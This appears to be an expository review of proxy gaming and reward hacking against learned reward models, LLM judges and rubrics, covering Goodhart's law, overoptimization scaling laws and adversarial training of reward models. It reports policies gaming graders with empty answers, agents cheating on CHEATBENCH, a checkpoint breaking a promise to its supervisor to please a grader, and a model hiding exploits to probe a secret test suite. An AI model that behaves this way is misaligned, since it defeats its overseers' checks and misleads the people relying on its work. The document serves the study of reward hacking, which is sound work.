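# Proxy gaming: can learned measures of quality withstand the systems trained to maximize them?

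## What is proxy gaming, and why call it a robustness problem?

Proxy gaming is raising a score by exploiting its errors, without serving the goal that the score stands for. It arises in AI because developers often cannot measure what they want, such as whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful. They therefore have a second neural network grade a system's outputs, and they train the system to earn higher grades. The grade is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the goal, and it is a learned proxy because a trained network computes it. Many researchers call this failure reward hacking. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called it proxy gaming and concluded that the grader has to withstand a system that benefits from its mistakes, much as a malware detector has to withstand people who write malware.

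In an early case from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. The grader was a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two summaries people prefer. After moderate training, a fairly small model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The team then optimized one policy (the model in training) much harder to score well on an earlier version of the reward model. For a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month, this policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and finished with "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics and a roommate's rent followed much the same template, with some of the same misspellings. The summaries kept the rough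 gist of each post, but after this much optimization the reward model's scores had become negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

### Training on a learned score

To build a reward model, developers show labelers a prompt x with two responses and ask which is better. The network reads a prompt and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, turns two such numbers into a probability. The chance that people prefer response a to response b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training then makes the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible by minimizing

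loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

where a is the response the labeler chose, b is the one the labeler rejected, and E averages over the collected comparisons. The loss depends only on the responses in that collection. Nothing in it fixes the score of a text that is out of distribution, or unlike anything the labelers compared.

Errors also occur within the range of the collected data. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was biased toward longer summaries before any policy had trained on it.

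Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the score as a reward. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers track how far this has moved the policy with the KL divergence. For each response that the trained policy π writes, take the logarithm of how much likelier π makes it than the starting policy π₀ did, and average:

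KL = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two policies write alike. The policy behind the fridge summary stood at about 250. Spread over 48 tokens (word pieces), the length limit in that task, this is more than five nats a token, so the trained policy typically gave each token well over a hundred times the probability that the starting policy did. To restrain such drift, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

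R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When the penalty is weak, the policy can produce outputs like the fridge summary.

A developer can also optimize against a score without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one that scores highest. This cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the KL divergence from that policy cannot exceed log n, a limit that reinforcement learning does not have. For n = 1,000, the limit is just under seven nats.

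Either way, the score comes under what this literature calls optimization pressure, and Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with the story of a governor of Delhi who paid bounties for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. A learned score can be written as true quality plus an error, and selecting for a high score selects for both higher quality and errors that raise the score. The top response out of a thousand is therefore more likely than the others to be one the grader overrates.

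Graders have changed since 2020, but they can still be gamed. Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave such a judge the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and asked for a yes or a no. In one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of bare openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. On a test set covering many subjects, the same judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, even with the reference answer in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 29% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4 only 0.5%.

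*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case that reached the public through OpenAI's models. It traces the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same problem. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI does not say how it computed the reward, so the episode is better evidence of how far the effects of a small bias in a reward can spread than of anything particular to learned graders.

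### The argument of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues start from a neural network that defines a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Developers then train another agent, perhaps also a neural network, to maximize that number. The first network mistakenly assigns high utility to some bad outcomes. The agent scores better when it reaches one of these outcomes, so its training pushes it toward them. This resembles how an attacker finds an adversarial example, an input crafted to make a network err, such as a photograph with a faint added pattern that leads a classifier to name the wrong object. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for exploitable loopholes.

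The paper places proxy gaming under alignment, its heading for giving AI systems the right objectives, and refers to its robustness section for this remedy. Its second remedy is monitoring. Anomaly detectors could watch an agent for unexpected behavior and help decide when to stop it, and other systems could check statements that people cannot verify in reasonable time. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this to human approval, a proxy that a model can raise by deceiving the people who give it.

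That example also shows a limit of the first remedy. Even if a reward model predicted human approval perfectly, a policy could still score well by misleading the humans. Robustness makes the reward model match the human judgments it learned from, but those judgments can still be wrong about whether the policy achieved the goal.

Hendrycks has restated the link between gaming and robustness several times. In a comment on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks described adversarial robustness as "needed for proxy gaming" and anomaly detection as an indispensable tool for detecting it. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the strongest version of the claim in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that a hypothetical function for human values that was fully robust "should be safe to optimize", reasoning that if a score becomes hard enough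 to game, an optimizer has to pursue the real objective instead.

In the same post, Hendrycks and Woodside write that no model at the time had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is about the simplest test in the field. Adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and adding them to its training data with correct labels, sharply reduced image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images. One criticism they list is that little knowledge seemed to pass between robustness research on images and on text, and most reward models grade text.

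The next year, in the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) described a policy that optimizes a proxy as "functionally adversarial" to it. The section on robustness now opened with proxy gaming. The two remedies were still to reduce the proxy's vulnerabilities or to catch the gaming early, so that a human can review it or the system can switch to a cautious fallback.

### How close is the analogy?

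Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change an input only slightly. This restriction makes the problem tractable, and it also means the correct answer is known, because a barely changed picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. In proxy gaming, an output does not have to stay close to any original. The word "Solution" is not a slightly altered proof, and the fridge summary resembles no summary that a labeler had seen. Somebody therefore has to judge each strange output to determine its correct score, which is easy for "Solution" but hard for a long argument with a subtle flaw.

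Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In their section on robustness, they ask researchers to study more than small perturbations, including attacks that people can plainly see and attacks whose form nobody knows in advance. They point out that a malicious program doesn't need to resemble a harmless one as long as it evades the detector. The analogy holds for robustness in this broad sense, which is also the kind researchers know least about how to achieve. The nearest thing to a size limit in RLHF is the KL penalty, but it restrains the policy's outputs on average, at a strength the developer chooses, so it doesn't limit how odd a single response can be.

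Proxy gaming also doesn't require an enemy, though the word "adversarial" suggests one. The attacker may be plain gradient descent, which makes whatever scored well slightly more probable at each step. Nobody told the policy of Zhao and colleagues to look for weaknesses in its judge. Best-of-n sampling involves no learning, yet it still favors responses that the grader overrates. Because the selection happens outside the policy, any good intentions the policy had would offer limited protection early on.

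The policy's biggest advantage over an attacker in the classical setting is its access to the scorer. The 2021 paper suggests that developers may be able to defend a system in practice if outsiders can send it few or no queries, but a policy in training receives a score for everything it writes. However, standard reinforcement learning uses only the scores, not the reward model's internals, whereas the strongest attacks on image classifiers use the classifier's gradients. The developer also owns both networks and can watch a training run, end it, or replace the scorer halfway. These options have no real counterpart in the classical setting, where a bank, for example, cannot tell a fraudster to stop after a thousand attempts.

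### Holes in hand-written scores

In the best-known example of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and it never finished the race. The game counted points exactly as its programmers had written the rules, but they had mistakenly treated points as a stand-in for racing well. Hendrycks and colleagues use the case to motivate their section on proxy gaming. However, a more robust neural network would not have helped, because no network computed the score; the programmers needed a better scoring rule.

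Much of what people now report as reward hacking in AI agents is of this kind. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents assignments in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but it can also find a file containing the true coordinates. Average cheating rates across the categories ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In one episode, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next action. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often lowered the rates but did not reliably bring them to zero.

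These are serious failures, and Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, cite the 2021 paper under the heading of proxy gaming. But an agent that copies the coordinates submits the right answer, so even a flawless grader of answers would give it full marks. The fault lies in what the task let the agent access and in what the grader could observe. One of the ten categories, sycophancy, comes closer to a fault in a learned score. It measures how far a model shifts its forecasts toward the user's views, and reward models can learn to favor agreement from the people who label their data. For the other nine, the benchmark shows how readily agents take a shortcut but gives little evidence about whether a hardened reward model would withstand optimization.

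### How good would a proxy have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take for a proxy to be safe under any optimization whatever. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the same under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

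J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Ties do not count as hacking.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

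The robot has only eight possible policies, one for each choice of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A trivial reward gives all policies the same value, and equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order. But if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can be nudged in any direction without leaving the set), then any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. The set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, meets this condition. So does the set of all policies that come within a fixed margin of the best possible score. According to the paper's abstract, two rewards can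 be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent pairs.

This follows from the geometry of expected reward, which is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward function therefore has one direction of steepest improvement in the space of those frequencies. Unless two reward functions share the same direction, some small step raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, and in an open set that step is available.

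The claim that a fully robust value function should be safe to optimize sets a strict condition, as the theorem shows. Across a continuous range of policies, a useful proxy that cannot be gamed must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. No reward model fitted to a finite number of noisy comparisons will do that, and Skalse and colleagues call learned rewards "almost certainly hackable".

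Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if the set contains any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. Training starts at one policy, follows one path and stops, so it may never move from the better policy in such a pair to the worse. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but no robot will solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also doesn't measure how much true reward would be lost by switching policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe approximately, with high probability, or under limited optimization. They recommend restricting the policies or the optimization, and validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

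## What happens to true quality as the proxy is pushed harder?

The 2020 summarization experiment used human judges to show that a reward model's score can keep rising while the summaries get worse. To find where the decline begins and what affects it, researchers must measure quality at many levels of optimization and for many reward models, which would be very expensive with human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They studied overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy's score past the point where true quality starts to fall.

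### An experiment with a known answer

Gao and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They made 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt, marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model only to measure the results.

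One prompt was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, "A sponge" scored highest on a proxy with 12 million parameters, with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. (Zero is the average for the policy before optimization.) Of a hundred responses, the proxy's highest-scoring one was about a tornado, with 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic, however, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

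### The two curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The average gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy's results. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty strength, which the previous section also called β. In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β how fast it erodes. The second formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

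Suppose, with invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold reward is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 2.5² = 6.25 nats. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at n of about 1,400. Ten samples already achieve most of the gain, with a gold reward of 0.90. At n = 60,000 the gold reward falls to 1.16, so the developer gets slightly worse responses than at the peak while drawing over forty times as many samples.

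Halving β to 0.1 moves the peak to d = 5 and doubles the gold reward there to 2.5. The KL divergence at the peak quadruples to 25 nats. Reaching it with best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion samples, far more than a developer could afford.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula is an empirical fit, but it predicted the gold rewards well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

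Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them. Some of the changes it makes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. A divergence of 10 nats therefore reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

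### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, and only β fell with size. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β moves the peak to a much larger d.

More data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The coefficients did not follow a clean formula as the number of comparisons grew.

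Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They start from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which some fraction p is relevant to any given prompt. However cleverly a developer uses the data, the policy cannot do better than to pick the best of those responses, and the best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy limited to a KL divergence of K faces a similar ceiling of σ√(2K). Together,

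gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The useful amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If p is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data ceiling by about 10%. A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law limits how much a policy can gain but does not predict how far quality falls if the developer keeps optimizing.

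Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to overoptimization. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. They tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that a much more capable policy would exploit a proxy no faster.

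### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways in which Goodhart's law operates. In the regressional kind, described earlier, selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

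Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the gain without reversing it. Let true quality X and noise Z be independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero. Among responses that score s on the proxy, average quality is

E[ X | X + Z = s ] = s × Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If noise varies as much as quality does, a response that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points above average in quality. A higher score still always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for small, bounded noise. But their gold rewards rose and then fell, so either the noise must have had a different distribution or something else must have caused the fall.

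Causal Goodhart also inflates scores. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then makes answers longer without making them more informative. In these experiments, this would look much like regressional Goodhart.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes answers outside the range in which the proxy tracked quality. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data but worse at ten times that length. Gao and colleagues consider this the main cause of the downturn and of the β term. They think a larger proxy has a smaller β because its scores stay accurate further from its training data, so they describe the fall in β as an improvement in robustness. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the shape of the curves. A small β shows that ordinary optimization found fewer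 damaging errors, but many could remain undetected because they did not search the larger proxies for inputs that would fool them.

Random error in the proxy can by itself make true quality fall as selection gets stronger, if the error is occasionally enormous. Suppose one response in 10,000 receives a random error of hundreds of points, while the rest differ by only a few. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will usually be a good one, but the highest-scoring of 100,000 will almost certainly be one with a huge error, and its quality will be ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, selecting for ever higher scores returns average quality to its starting level. If the tails of the error are light enough and quality has no upper limit, selection can raise quality indefinitely.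 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a worse case, in which power-law errors make score and quality negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, ordinary model outputs and a search for high-scoring strings. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, which favors Gao and colleagues' explanation. However, the reassuring theorems require errors to be independent of quality, and errors in real reward models probably are not.

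### Policies that reason about their grader

The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

By 2026, some models were reasoning about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, for example, the automated grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If the copies then used different quotation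 marks, their choices showed whether they were following the grader or the leadership.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed relatively little over training. Højmark and colleagues then tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its assignment only by breaking that promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

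The accompanying blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes an example without such documents. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A checkpoint from late in training reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

This is one ingredient of adversarial Goodhart, but the checkpoints did what they believed a grader would reward rather than searching for its flaws. The grader in the documents also checked code rather than predicting human preferences, and all the evidence on change over training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues do cite a case closer to manipulation, in which the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite. None of these studies measured gold reward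 for such a policy as optimization increased. Gao and colleagues' curves describe policies that find a proxy's errors by chance, and may underestimate how much gold reward falls when policies look for those errors.

### Training with no separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. In effect, the policy becomes its own reward model, with an implicit reward proportional to log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

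The problem can persist even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the same Reddit summarization task that Stiennon and colleagues used. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse.

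Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in d, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than they support any exact shape for the curve.

The cause is that the comparisons don't fully determine which policy minimizes the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimizes the loss, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on the third, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities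 of the first two. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave many such gaps.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' comparison of policies. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or no decline under IPO. The policy in these methods is also the implicit reward model, so this result agrees with the earlier finding that larger proxies are less susceptible to overoptimization.

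### Rubrics and LLM judges

In much recent training, an LLM judge grades each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same rubrics.

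At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
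| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then stalled. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, this policy's score followed the familiar rise and fall, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept its gains to the end. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed the same rise in rejected credits.

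The judges made ordinary mistakes. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, when they read in a claim it never made, or when it addressed the right topic but missed the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once, and researchers cannot easily tell which of them the policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias by adding a bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, blessings, or self-praise. They separately tracked the score without the bonus.

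The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find a feature sooner if good responses contained it more often. It exploited blessings in medical answers first, but took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise, which was more common in poor responses. In the other two cases, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the policy to find by chance during the run. So if a policy doesn't game a judge in a short run, that is weak evidence that the judge has no exploitable bias.

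The damage also varied. Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, below its starting point. It ended at 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, so gaming removed most of the improvement but didn't make the policy worse than before training.

### When the reference is also a model

All of these experiments except the original summarization study measure true quality with another model. This makes them affordable but limits what they can show about human judgment. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses was a sentence about potholes letting water into the road. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement.

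Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The panel is therefore not necessarily right when it disagrees with the strong judge, and some of the credits that the judge gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. The weak judge scored about 75, so the growing gap in its runs is easier to interpret as error.

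The panel's preference also depended on whether its members used the rubric. With it, they preferred the policy trained by the strong medical judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Even a perfectly accurate judge of those rubrics would have pushed the policy toward long answers with more mistakes.

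Human judges can also be misled, as Hendrycks and colleagues had warned. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to make evaluators think it was grasping a ball. Their own experiment cannot expose this kind of failure, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If a policy learned to produce answers that people wrongly approve of, and the gold model had learned to score those answers highly, the gold score would keep rising.

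## Can a learned proxy be hardened by attacking it?

A policy in training finds a reward model's errors by accident. Before any policy trains on the reward model's scores, a developer could look for these errors deliberately and train the reward model to give the overrated responses lower scores. But it is hard to tell which high-scoring responses are bad, since many deserve their scores and paying people to check thousands of odd texts is expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model to pick out the suspicious ones. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to attack the reward model, then retrains the reward model on the attacks that succeed.

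### How Adv-RM works

Call the target reward model r₁ and the second one r₂, both rescaled so that scores average zero with a standard deviation of one. For each prompt x, a threshold T(x) is the average score that r₁ gives to ordinary responses from the starting policy. The attacker is a language model that trains by reinforcement learning on this reward:

r₁(x, y) − λ r₂(x, y) if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

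r₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The constant C ensures that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10, and assuming 0.5 clears the threshold, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 30.5. A response that scores 1 on both earns −9. The attacker therefore earns the most by writing text that the second model rates as very poor and the target still rates as above average.

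The attack relies on both the unequal weights on the two models and the threshold. In a gold-reward test, the full attack succeeded 93% of the time by a strict standard, compared with 16% with equal weights and 0% without the threshold.

A filter then keeps only responses that clear the threshold and have a disagreement at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each remaining response becomes the rejected answer in a training pair, and the preferred answer is an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target had scored above average. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked the new model too. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

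### What disagreement can reveal

No human checks the new labels, so the method depends on disagreement being a sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Disagreement between the models had almost no correlation with gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but on the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70. Small disagreements are mostly noise, while large ones tend to occur on text unlike the training data, and such text is usually bad.

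This helps explain why a simpler defence, the ensemble, has a mixed record. In an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models and uses their average score, sometimes minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce overoptimization, especially when the members differ in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. But some kinds of gaming survived because every member made similar errors.

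A little algebra shows why. Write the score from model i as

rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

where q is true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and uᵢ is the model's own error. Averaging K models leaves q and c untouched. If the individual errors are independent and equally large, the variance of their average falls to 1/K of its former size. The difference between two models is u₁ − u₂, in which c does not appear. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges: disagreement is blind to an error they all share, and a policy can still exploit that error after averaging.

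*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports results from training on school-level mathematics problems. The reward curve was smoother with several models as evaluators than with one, but late in training the reward still rose while the share of correct answers fell.

Adv-RM has the same blind spot. The attacker gets no reward for finding a response that both reward models overrate, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

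### Who confirms that an attack worked?

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third favored text without punctuation. An attack counted as a success if the target model ranked the resulting response above an ordinary one but an independent judge ranked it below.

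| Target reward model | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from only 50 examples per method, so the lower two are uncertain by several points. The 24% is striking because a developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that the second reward model resisted most attacks, when human judges found that it did not. Part of the gap between the human and LLM figures may come from the scoring, since an LLM judge had to prefer the ordinary response in both orders of presentation. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that the attacks may fool LLM judges.

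Ordinary training rarely reaches these errors. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on each reward model for three times the best number of steps, human raters confirmed only 18% to 24% of the resulting examples as failures. Many of the others were decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting.

### What the hardened reward models gained

In a test using 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on real human preferences, a policy trained against the hardened model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against the ordinary model. The run with the ordinary model peaked at about 80 steps. In the gold-reward test, hardening improved the policy's best quality only slightly. It mostly postponed the decline, which is useful to a developer who cannot tell exactly when to stop training.

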